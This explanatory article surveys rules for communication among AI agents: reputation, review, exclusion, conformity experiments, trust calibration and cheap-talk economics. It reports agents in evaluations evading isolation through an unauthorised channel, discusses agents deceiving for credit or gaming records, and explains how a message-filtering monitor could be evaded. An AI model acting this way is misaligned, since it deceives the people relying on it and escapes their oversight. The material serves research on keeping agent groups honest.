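# Reputation, review and exclusion rules for communication among AI agents

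## What are rules for communication among AI agents?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over several steps. It reads files, runs programs, calls other software and uses the results to choose its next action. Such agents increasingly work in groups. For example, one agent searches, another writes code and a third checks the code, and each acts on messages from the others. A report is a message that makes a claim about the world and that another agent may act on. Rules for communication determine who may send reports, which reports count, and what happens when a report turns out to be wrong. An institution is a set of such rules fixed outside any single agent.

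Designers of rules for communication among AI agents turn most readily to reputation, review and exclusion. Reputation is a record of past conduct, tied to an identity, that changes how others treat later reports. In review, another agent assesses a report before or after others rely on it. Exclusion removes an agent's right to send reports or have them counted, either temporarily or permanently.

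Anyone who deploys a group of agents has to choose rules for them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, lists what designers determine, knowingly or not: communication, information, whether agents act simultaneously or in sequence, disagreement, exit, and how separate answers are combined into one. Letting every agent read every message is also a rule, even if the designer gave it little thought.

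### An example: five agents check patches

Suppose five agents check software patches, small changes meant to fix a fault in a program. For each patch, each agent reports "works" or "fails" and how sure it is. Half of the patches work. Agent R says it is 90% sure of every verdict, but it is right 70% of the time, both on patches that work and on patches that fail. The other agents and whoever approves the patches must decide how much to rely on R.

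Taking R at its word does more damage than the gap between 90 and 70 suggests. Someone who believes R expects 10 wrong verdicts in 100 and gets 30. The trouble grows when R disagrees with others. The standard way to combine independent verdicts is to multiply their odds, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1, while 70% means 7 to 3. Let R report "works" while two colleagues, each right 70% of the time and each stating 70%, report "fails". At face value the odds that the patch works are 9 × 3/7 × 3/7, about 1.65 to 1, or 62%. Put in R's real record and they are 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7, which is 3 to 7, or 30%. So R overrules two colleagues who are exactly as good, because it states a larger number. (The multiplication also assumes that the agents err independently. Agents that share a model or a source may well fail on the same patches, and these are correlated errors.)

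### Changing the agent or changing the rules

A designer can change R by swapping in a stronger model, training it to state 70%, or rewriting its prompt. The designer can also leave R alone and change the rules around it, for instance by replacing R's stated confidence with its track record in every report. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, calls the first an intelligence intervention and the second an institutional one. A better reasoner computes more from the information it receives, while different rules change how the group combines that information.

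The case for working on the rules is strongest where nobody controls all the agents. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) addresses systems in which different people build the agents for different purposes and no agent has access to another's internal state. Its framework lets each agent decide when to speak and what to say, and regulates only the interaction. If R belongs to another company, outsiders can't change its prompt, but they can still regulate the form in which it delivers its verdicts.

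However, rules require computation and can themselves fail, as Han points out. R's track record becomes misleading once its owner installs a new model. And if R were right 99% of the time, much of the effort spent on rules for it would be wasted. Han has measured the two interventions against each other to see which achieves more.

A prompt instruction such as "report only what you have tested" could be seen as either a change to R or a rule. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a grammar that Sue Crawford and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. A full rule names whom it binds, whether they must, may or must not act, the action, the condition, and an "or else". In the patch group, such a rule could be that agents that check patches (whom) must (force) attach a test log (action) whenever they report "works" (condition),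 or else the verdict does not count. Without the "or else", it is a norm, and compliance depends on the agent's own dispositions. *Institutional AI* classifies prompts as norms.

Han's definition is wider because it also covers arrangements without any penalty, such as deciding which agent receives which evidence. It excludes two things that can look like rules: asking the same model more times, and reformatting a report without changing its information or what anyone may do with it.

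### The four kinds of rule

Han writes an institution as four components, I = ⟨ρ, V, U, Φ⟩. At each step t the agents send reports r(t). The shared record p then changes according to

p(t) = U(p(t−1), V(r(t))),

and the decider acts on Φ(p(t)), which need not be the whole record. The symbols are easier to follow with one of R's verdicts in hand.

The first component, ρ, covers who may see and report what. For example, it covers whether R sees the other verdicts before giving its own, and whether R may report on security patches or only on changes to the interface. If all five agents read the same summary by the patch's author and none reads the code, their verdicts all depend on one source.

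V, the admission rule, determines which reports enter the shared record. The patch group might refuse any "works" report that lacks a test log. Checking only the log's format does little, because a correctly formatted log can still describe a test that nobody ran. A stricter rule requires a second agent to repeat the test.

U is the rule for updating the record. When a patch that R passed breaks the program a week later, somebody has to mark the old verdict as wrong and perhaps reopen decisions that relied on it. If entries are only added and never corrected, the error will keep circulating.

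Φ governs what the decider sees. The same stored data can be shown as a tally ("four say works, one says fails") or as a list of five verdicts, each beside its sender's record and test log. The two versions can easily lead to different decisions.

Reputation does not sit in one of these places. The designer keeps it up to date under U, but it makes a difference only where another rule uses it: to admit R's verdicts without a second test, say, or to show them with less weight. Review before acceptance belongs to V, and review afterwards to U, since it corrects what the record already holds. Exclusion comes in two forms. Under ρ, R can no longer send anything. Under V, R may go on sending verdicts that nobody counts. The second is milder in a way that matters, because a muted agent builds up no new record and so cannot show that it has improved. (Many schemes put a warning or a lesser penalty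 before either.)

These rules govern only the channels that the designer knows about. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with a case from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. An admission rule on the official record would not have applied to any of them.

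### Trust, and what would justify it

Trustworthiness is how often an agent's reports on a given kind of question are right. R's is 70% on patches, but that average could combine different rates for different kinds of patch. With equal numbers of each, R might be right on 90% of interface patches and on 50% of patches to code that runs in parallel, which is no better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes a similar point about people, saying that we seldom simply trust someone but trust them to do something. How much a score shows also depends on the mix of questions. If 70% of all patches worked, an agent could match R's score by reporting "works" every time without opening a file.

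Trust is how far one agent relies on another's reports, as shown by the weight it gives them or the checks it skips. This definition is narrower than the usual one. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people rely on machines, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, because behaviour also depends on other things, such as workload. An AI agent's attitude, if it has one, is hard to measure, so Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses behaviour alone. Checking a partner takes resources, and an agent that checks less because of the partner's record is taking a risk on that partner. Chen has each model play a series of cooperative games and compares it with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games, so that habitual caution is not mistaken for distrust. For example, if agent S reruns the tests on six in ten verdicts when it has no history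 with the sender, but on one in ten once it knows R, that drop is S's trust in R.

Trust is miscalibrated when it is higher than the sender's trustworthiness warrants (over-trust) or lower (under-trust). The warranted level also depends on how much S loses by checking and by acting on a wrong verdict. Suppose a rerun always reveals a wrong verdict but means a loss of 1 unit, while acting on a wrong verdict means a loss of 5. If R were right 90% of the time, skipping the rerun would lose 0.5 units on average, so S should skip it. At 70%, skipping loses 1.5 units on average, so S should rerun, and it over-trusts R by not doing so. A colleague that discards R's verdicts unread under-trusts R, because it loses a signal that is right 70% of the time. Lee and See add a further failing, poor resolution, in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. S would show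 it by checking R about as often as it checks an agent that is right 99% of the time.

A sender is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one way to test this. The model first states the probability that it will answer a question correctly, then answers the same question many times. The two are compared using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. One simple rule is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. R, which states 90% but is right 70% of the time, scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 on average. Stating 70% would have scored 0.21, while stating 50% every time, which conveys no knowledge at all,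 would have scored 0.25, the same as stating 90%.

Being calibrated doesn't make R more accurate, though. If R states 70% for every patch, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole run but still wrong just as often, and the others can't use that number to pick out the doubtful patches.

An audit is a check of selected reports against evidence, and checkability is the probability that an audit of a false report reveals that it is false. Han treats the two separately because either can fail without the other. If the patch group audits one verdict in ten by running a full test suite that exposes 80% of wrong verdicts, each wrong verdict has a 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, chance of being caught. The group should then expect to find two or three of R's 30 errors in 100 verdicts. Auditing more verdicts would catch more errors, unless the suite never runs the code that the patch changed. In that case checkability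 is zero, and even auditing every verdict would reveal no errors.

### Mistakes, overconfidence and deception

R reports "works, 90%", and the patch fails. From this one event nobody can tell which of three faults is to blame.

The error may be an honest mistake or a sign of overconfidence. Even a well-calibrated agent that states 90% is wrong one time in ten, so a rule that punished every error would punish that agent too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as the estimated probability of success minus the true rate. In its experiments, which are a real version of the patch example, agents estimate a coding task's chance of success before the work starts, while it is under way and after the patch is complete. By this measure R is overconfident by 20 percentage points, but it takes a series of verdicts to establish that.

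The remaining possibility is that R was deceptive and reported "works" even though its own tests pointed to "fails", perhaps because it earns credit for every patch that goes through. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a standard definition of lying as stating something the speaker believes is false with the intention that the receiver accept it as true. To apply this to a model, the benchmark poses a question once neutrally and once under pressure to deceive. It treats the neutral answer as the model's belief if that answer is consistent with answers to related questions. It then measures honesty by comparing the pressured statement with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. A model can do badly on either alone.

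The method requires some access to what the model believes, which is often unavailable. In such cases, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no operational definition. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) avoids this problem by defining a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have understood this. If R can look up its own record, its "90% sure" counts as a negligent falsehood, whatever R believes.

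This standard is convenient for rule writers because it depends on conduct, but the three faults still need different remedies. A second check can catch honest mistakes, and discounting an agent's stated confidence can correct for steady overconfidence. Neither reliably protects against a deceiver, which can report accurately on nine trivial patches and save its false report for the tenth.

### Where the ideas come from

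Researchers on multi-agent systems were writing such rules long before language models. They borrowed the economist Douglass North's description of institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and built "electronic institutions". Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) write in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* that these fix what agents may and may not do, and under what circumstances. Their usual example is a Spanish fish market, where buyers must register before they bid and the protocol binds roles, whoever fills them. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) distinguishes some early systems, in which agents could not violate norms, from open systems, in which researchers expect an agent to break a norm when doing so is worth the consequences. The patch group needs both approaches because software can reject a verdict without an attached log, but it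 cannot stop R from reporting something false.

The other sources are studies of human groups. Ostrom studied how communities maintain shared resources through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and resolving conflicts. Philosophers of science asked how a group comes to know things reliably. Helen Longino stressed public standards and a real response to criticism, Philip Kitcher stressed the value of pursuing rival approaches, and Kevin Zollman showed in formal models that more communication can lead a group to agree too early. Törnberg draws on both traditions but warns against copying them wholesale. Human institutions often rely on lasting identities, whereas an operator can copy an agent such as R, replace it or restart it under a new name, so that R's poor record no longer counts against anyone. He would therefore hold the people or organisations that run the agents accountable.

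## How well do AI agents judge each other's messages?

When R sends a wrong verdict and no rule stops it, the outcome depends on the colleagues who read it. Some of them will have reached the right verdict on their own and may keep it or drop it. Researchers study this choice by having a model answer a question alone and then showing it answers supposedly given by other agents. They call it conformity when the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one that its peers agree on. The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to compare the lengths of lines after his helpers had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group in about 32% of trials.

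### Wrong peers and right peers

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in this way. The models have 14 to 70 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2026. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects; GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the peers' answers themselves, so they could change what the peers said and keep everything else fixed. The table gives the share of correct answers that models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

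| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Random instability explains little of why models abandon correct answers when their peers unanimously disagree, because 84% to 89% of the abandoned answers changed to exactly the answer the peers had given. Lucky guesses explain more, since a model that guessed right has no reason to keep its answer. Among answers that models had already kept against one wrong peer, the rate of abandonment falls to 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, so models still lose many known answers.

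Models also varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat abandoned 1.8% of its correct answers when a unanimous group disagreed, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat abandoned 83.7%. Model size did not predict conformity, but more accurate models conformed less (a correlation of −0.64), and the link was stronger across the 57 subjects (−0.92). Yi conformed least on both multiple-choice sets, yet it abandoned 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, where it could not check a fact by working it out. A designer who tests an agent on one kind of question therefore learns little about how often it will conform on another.

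In this experiment, peers who claimed certainty persuaded slightly less than peers who just stated the answer, although R's habit of stating 90% suggests that confident agents win arguments. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) summarises earlier studies that found the opposite, so the effect may depend on the wording and the models. More worryingly, adding the one-line reason "It aligns with the standard interpretation" changed slightly more answers than the bare claim did, even though it gives no support for the answer. Hussain and Nielbo infer that models treat a stated reason as evidence, which would mean that they accept very poor evidence.

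Studies disagree about how useful it is for models to yield to peers who are right. Qu and colleagues gave 2,500 questions to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none newer than 2024, and showed each model six scripted peers. When all six were wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, against 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six were right, models corrected 51.5% of their mistakes, against 32.7% with split peers. The difference from split peers was therefore larger when all six were wrong. But in the split condition three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the comparison already favoured the right answer. This left less room for improvement when all six peers were right and more room for damage when all six were wrong.

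The averages also mix very different models. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers, who misled it on 95.5% of the questions it had right and corrected it on 98.2% of those it had wrong. Gemma-2-9B changed its answers much less often in both cases (18.4% and 5.0%). In Hussain and Nielbo's larger and newer pool, models were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, unanimous correct peers fixed about 59% of mistakes, while unanimous wrong peers spoiled 23% of correct answers. Being easier to mislead than to correct therefore seems to be a trait of some small models rather than of AI agents in general.

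### Labels that carry no information

Agents usually know something about who is speaking, even if only a name. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers and varied only the peers' labels. The models conformed in 13.3% of cases when the peers were unlabelled. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group (other AIs, the same model family, or an arbitrary "Group Blue") and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group. The arbitrary colour labels had the largest effect, cutting conformity to 4.2% when the peers were "Group Green". The lower rates do not reflect better judgment, because the models discounted outsiders without checking their answers.

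Credentials also influenced agents. They conformed to peers labelled as safety-aligned 19.6% of the time and to peers labelled as not aligned 6.2% of the time, although nobody had verified either label and the answers were equally wrong. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, when peers were split, calling one of them something like "team leader" raised the share of spoiled answers from 15.6% to 20.6%. An attacker that can write its own job title can gain some influence this way.

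Among Asch's human subjects, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Hussain and Nielbo found a weaker effect in models (second row of the table). Soffer and colleagues found that labels can reverse the effect. When a correct outsider contradicted a wrong majority from the model's own group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed that reversal and most other label effects, and halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%. Step-by-step reasoning helps less if operators save money by running small agents without it.

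In these three studies the experimenters wrote the peers' answers. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests persuasion between pairs of models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The results vary widely with the setting. The estimated effect from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 was −0.01, +0.64, 0 and −0.20 in four settings. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 Mini, it was between +0.38 and +0.46 in the first three. So the stronger models of early 2026 do not reliably resist persuasion either, and no single number describes how persuadable one of them is.

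### A stag hunt with altered reports

Much joint work is worth starting only if enough others take part, so the right choice depends on what the other agents do, unlike the answer to a quiz question. Game theorists model this as a stag hunt. Each player chooses Stag, which earns a reward only if enough others choose it too, or Hare, which earns a modest one regardless.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of two to five agents play this game for up to four rounds. In the main setting there are five agents, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose Stag. A Stag player then gets 4, or 0 if the hunt fails, while a Hare player always gets 2. Stag is therefore worth choosing if the chance that at least two of the other four join is at least one half. If each of them joins independently with probability q, that requires

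1 − (1−q)⁴ − 4q(1−q)³ ≥ ½,

which holds once q reaches about 0.39. Fairly modest trust in the others is enough.

The agents speak in a fixed order, and each can read the move, confidence and one-sentence justification that every earlier speaker announced. Some agents are "corrupted" but are not told so. After a corrupted agent chooses its move, the simulator flips the move, has the same model write a justification for the flipped move, and keeps the original confidence. The other agents are not told which agents are corrupted or how many. The study used seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The newest models date from around the turn of 2026.

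The hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds with one of the five agents corrupted, but in only 12% with four. Most of that drop comes from the simulator flipping moves, not from a loss of trust. The hunt needs three Stags, so if all five agents choose Stag, it succeeds when the simulator flips two of them and fails when it flips three, whatever the agents believed. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted the moves the agents had chosen before any flipping. By that count, the share of rounds with at least three Stags declined gradually, from 97% with one corrupted agent to 78% with four.

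The payoffs suggest that the 78% is not a sign of robustness. An agent that ignored every report and always chose Hare would have earned 2 per round. The honest agents earned less, averaging 1.70 with three corrupted colleagues and 1.44 with four. The prompt told them to help the group reach the best outcome, which may have kept them choosing Stag. They did respond to the reports they read. Their probability of choosing Stag was about 50 percentage points higher when all earlier reports were Stag than when none were, though the paper presents this only as a correlation.

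The experiment cannot show how well agents spot false messages, because when the simulator flips an agent's report, it also flips the move that is scored. The flipped report misstates what the agent chose but matches the scored move, so a colleague is right to believe it. Testing this would require changing the report but not the move, a condition Liu and colleagues acknowledge is missing. They also had no five-agent groups free of corruption to compare with.

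### Prompts that ask for scepticism

The simplest way to improve a receiver is to tell it to be more careful. Hussain and Nielbo tested this with two scores. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers all agree on a wrong one, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers all agree on the correct one. A method that scores well only on resistance may have made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Two of their prompts, Empowered Persona and Reflection, came from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which introduced an early benchmark for conformity among agents. The table shows the change in resistance, then receptivity, in percentage points.

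| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate: one peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation: ignore how the peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona: you are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
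| Anchored Reconsideration: switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first: work through the question step by step | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

The first five methods and the untreated models lie close to a straight line on each dataset (R² between 0.80 and 0.90), with receptivity falling as resistance rises. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off, but its results lie on the same line. They argue that nothing in the exchange distinguishes a confident peer that is right from one that is wrong, so an instruction can only change how much the model relies on its peers in general.

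Whether Reflection improves accuracy overall depends on the group. On MMLU, for every 100 correct answers that unanimous wrong peers contradict, Reflection preserves an additional 7.9. For every 100 wrong answers that unanimous right peers contradict, it prevents 15.3 corrections (about 44 are corrected instead of about 60). Reflection therefore produces a net gain only if peers wrongly contradict a correct agent about twice as often as they rightly contradict a mistaken one. That would be strange in a group of competent, independent agents, but it could easily happen if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

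Reasoning first differs from the other prompts because it can produce something new. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that rely on recall, it changed neither reliably. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the results, but a rater unfamiliar with the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. GPQA answers can also be worked out, but these models rarely do so correctly, and reasoning lowered receptivity there as the other prompts did. Qu and colleagues report something similar for their small models: step-by-step reasoning reduced the damage only when all the peers were wrong, and a request to reflect and revise made the models more reluctant to change any answer. For the patch group, this suggests having each agent run the tests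 before it reads the other verdicts. Hussain and Nielbo expect that a tool that returns an independent check would improve on the trade-off between resistance and receptivity where reasoning fails to, but they have not tested this.

### Training, stated confidence and memory

Training changes the model itself, so in principle it can do more than a prompt. Training for calibration would teach R to state 70% instead of 90%, but this helps only if receivers weigh the number properly. The models in Hussain and Nielbo's test fell somewhat short of this, since they marked down "absolutely certain" without any record from which to judge whether the certainty was deserved. Calibration also doesn't survive tampering. In the stag hunt, every altered report carried the confidence that the agent had attached to the opposite move.

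Training a receiver to resist bad advice, like prompting it to, can also make it reject good advice. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues in which suitable training data made models less inclined to agree with mistaken human users, but the study did not measure how much good advice those models rejected. The loss could be considerable. They also cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, and more so when the researchers had optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. A judge trained never to change its mind would lose that gain. Training should therefore reward both rejecting bad messages and accepting good ones. It is most likely to work when good and bad messages differ in content, for example because one includes the log of a test that the receiver can rerun. When both are bare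 assertions, as in the experiment above, training can't teach the receiver to tell them apart.

An agent can also remember who was right before. Liu and colleagues compared their agents' moves with three simple formulas. One that only counts the Stag reports so far in the round matched 82.9% of the moves, one that carries over some expectation from earlier rounds matched 84.6%, and one that also weights each speaker by its record matched 85.0%. If the agents kept track of who was reliable, it made little visible difference over four rounds.

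The choice of record matters at least as much as the memory. In the third formula, a speaker earns a point when its report matches the group's result, and its weight is its points divided by its rounds, starting with one free point and one free round. Suppose all five agents choose Stag and the simulator flips four of their reports to Hare. The flipped reports make the hunt fail and therefore match the result, so those four speakers keep a weight of 1, while the weight of the one speaker whose honest Stag report got through drops to ½. Memory also has a drawback, because agents tend to check a partner less once its record is good.

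### Reading a model's attention

A language model has components called attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give every earlier piece of the text. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to flag doubtful messages. Its dataset contains more than 20,000 messages, most of which break exactly one of six standards: factual accuracy, logic, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language. A monitoring model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads each message in context, and the method averages the attention that falls on the message for each of the model's 32 head positions. Six small statistical classifiers each use the resulting 32 numbers to estimate the probability of one kind of fault, and the system drops any message that scores above a threshold.

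He and colleagues tested this in small groups of agents, usually four, on physics, programming, mathematics and general questions, under four kinds of attack. The monitor caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the same messages caught only 50% to 68%, so a model's internal activity can reveal more than the ratings it gives. One attack rewrites messages in transit to make the group refuse its task. On physics questions in a fully connected group, the filter cut this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. The filter was less effective against attacks that plant subtle errors. In the same group, one of these raised the error rate from 39.6% without an attack to 68.3%, and the filter brought it down to 47.9%.

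The filter also discarded useful advice, dropping 7% to 10% of messages in runs without any attack. The paper's text puts the resulting loss of accuracy below 2%, but its results show error rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. The method needs access only to the monitoring model's internals, and it worked about as well when the agents ran on GPT-4o. The monitoring model and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and stronger agents may write false messages that are harder to detect.

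The classifier was least reliable on factual accuracy, where it wrongly flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual error, compared with 2% to 10% for the other five standards. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web. Attention seems to be quite a good signal of whether a message is off topic or contradicts itself, but checking whether a well-written claim is true often requires outside evidence.

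The system also tracks each agent's record and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every attacker and no innocent agent, but the attackers did nothing except attack. An agent that lies in half of its messages would stay in the group if the monitor flagged 85% of its lies and 8% of its other messages, because only about 47% of its messages would be flagged. The paper argues that the system would expose an agent that behaves well at first and then turns, but does not test this.

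### Evidence that never arrives

Suppose half of all patches work, and S receives five reports that a particular patch works, each from an agent that is right 70% of the time. If the five agents tested the patch independently, the odds that it works are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and S can be 98.6% sure. If all five read the same summary by the patch's author without running the code, their reports count as one, and S should be 70% sure. The five messages can be identical in both cases. If S knew how often such groups share a source, it could choose a reasonable figure in between, but that figure would be too low for the independent group and too high for the group that shared a source.

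Missing evidence is also hard to recover. If nobody ran the part of the program that the patch changed, the messages contain no report of a failure there, and S cannot deduce one from what they do contain. S can run the test itself, but then it does the work it had hoped to delegate. Alternatively, a rule can require each report to list the files the sender opened and the tests it ran, although a sender that gains from a favourable verdict may falsify the list.

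## When does it pay an agent to report honestly?

A sender's own list of its tests is an example of what economists call cheap talk. Such messages are free to send, need not be true, and change the outcome only by changing what the receiver believes. Cheap talk can work well when both sides want the same thing, because the sender has no reason to mislead. It works less well as their interests diverge.

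### How much a free message can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a better-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects both. In every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect divides the range of things it might know into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof of this result, which still holds.

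Suppose R knows the probability θ that a patch works, and the group considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The group chooses what share of its machines to patch and wants that share to equal θ. R's owner earns something from each installation, so R wants the share to be θ + 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen share and its ideal. If the group believed R's figures, R would add 0.1 to each one. The group would learn to subtract 0.1, R would then add more, and no exact figure could stay credible.

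R can still report honestly if its message is less precise. Suppose it reports only "low" or "high", with the border at θ = 0.3. The group installs the patch on 15% of machines after "low" and on 65% after "high", the midpoints of the two intervals. At θ = 0.3, R wants 40%, which is equally far from both. Below the border R prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so it has no reason to misreport. If b is the gap between the two sides' ideals, the maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N−1)b < 1. A gap of 0.1 allows two intervals and a gap of 0.05 allows three. If the gap is 0.25 or more, R can't convey any information.

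A small penalty for lying has little effect. Kartik (2003) found in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that as the penalty for misreporting shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk. Making reports verifiable has a larger effect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second tradition, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A log that the test software sends directly to the group fits this second tradition, while a log that R types out is cheap talk. If R can withhold a log but not falsify it, a missing log is suspicious, because an agent whose test passed would have shown it.

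### Losing the group's trust

The group will ask R about many patches, so a lie now can cost R its influence later. Let g be R's gain from one false report, d the probability that the group detects it, and v the value to R of being believed in one later round. R values a gain one round ahead at a fraction D of the same gain today, perhaps because the dealings may end before then. Economists call D the discount factor. If the group never believes R again after catching a lie, R loses v in every later round, which today is worth

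D·v + D²·v + D³·v + … = D·v/(1−D).

It suffers this loss with probability d, so honesty pays if

d·D·v/(1−D) ≥ g.

With g = 1, v = 0.2 and D = 0.9, the future that R puts at risk is worth 1.8, so d must be at least 1/1.8, or 0.56. The patch group's audit catches 8% of wrong verdicts, so its d is 0.08, which is far too low. To keep R honest at that rate, either v would have to be about 1.39, which is more than R gains from the lie, or D would have to be 0.984. If D is the chance that the dealings continue, that means about 62 further rounds on average instead of nine.

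More auditing can't make up for a very short future. In this example, if D is below 0.83, everything R could lose is worth less than 1, and R gains by lying even when detection is certain. Late detection has a similar effect. If a bad patch is discovered five rounds later than assumed, R is trusted for five more rounds, and d has to be 0.94. With a delay of six rounds, even certain detection is not enough.

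Honest mistakes make the condition harder to meet, because from outside they can look like lies. Let e be the probability that an honest report brings the same penalty. Then only the difference d − e discourages lying, and R's standing is worth less because R may lose it anyway. The condition becomes

(d − e)·D·v/(1 − D(1−e)) ≥ g.

If 5% of honest reports trigger the penalty, d must rise from 0.56 to 0.86. At 10%, no value of d is high enough. Permanently ignoring an agent after a wrong verdict can therefore make lying more attractive, because honest agents don't expect to keep their standing for long either.

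### Paying for accurate probabilities

R's usual fault is overconfidence, which is less clear-cut than a lie. Proper scoring rules suit this fault because they charge for the size of the overstatement. If p is the true probability and q the one R states, the expected squared penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

R's statement affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. Overstating by 20 points adds 0.2², or 0.04, so R's average penalty is 0.25 for stating 90%, compared with 0.21 for an honest 70%.

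Squaring the gap between q and the outcome matters because R would do better by exaggerating if the penalty were the plain gap. Its average penalty would then be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The squared rule also gives R a reason to test more. If more testing would make R right 90% of the time, its expected penalty would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, so R should do that testing if the effort, measured in the same units, is less than 0.12.

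However, a proper rule makes honesty best only if R gains nothing else from the number it states. Suppose confident reports win R more business, worth 0.04 for every ten points of stated confidence. R then minimises (q−p)² − 0.4q, so the best q is p + 0.2, which is the 90% that R states. The group would have to make the penalty 20 times larger to reduce the overstatement to one point. The group also has to learn whether the patch worked. If it finds out for only one patch in ten, it needs a penalty ten times larger for the same effect.

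### When the wish to look good hides evidence

Many groups judge agents by how many correct verdicts they give, without asking for probabilities. Suppose 80% of patches work, and R's test gives the right result 70% of the time whether or not the patch works. Of all patches, 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% work but fail the test, and 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% are broken and fail it. A patch that fails the test therefore still works with probability 24/38, or about 0.63. If R wants its verdict to be right, it should report "works" whatever the test shows. It will then be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% if it reports the test result.

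R's record looks better this way, but its verdicts now give the group no information. With the earlier losses of 1 unit for a rerun and 5 for acting on a wrong verdict, the group loses an average of 1 unit per patch whether it reruns the tests or trusts R (0.2 × 5 = 1). If it knew R's test results, it would rerun only after a failure and would lose 0.68, about a third of a unit less per patch.

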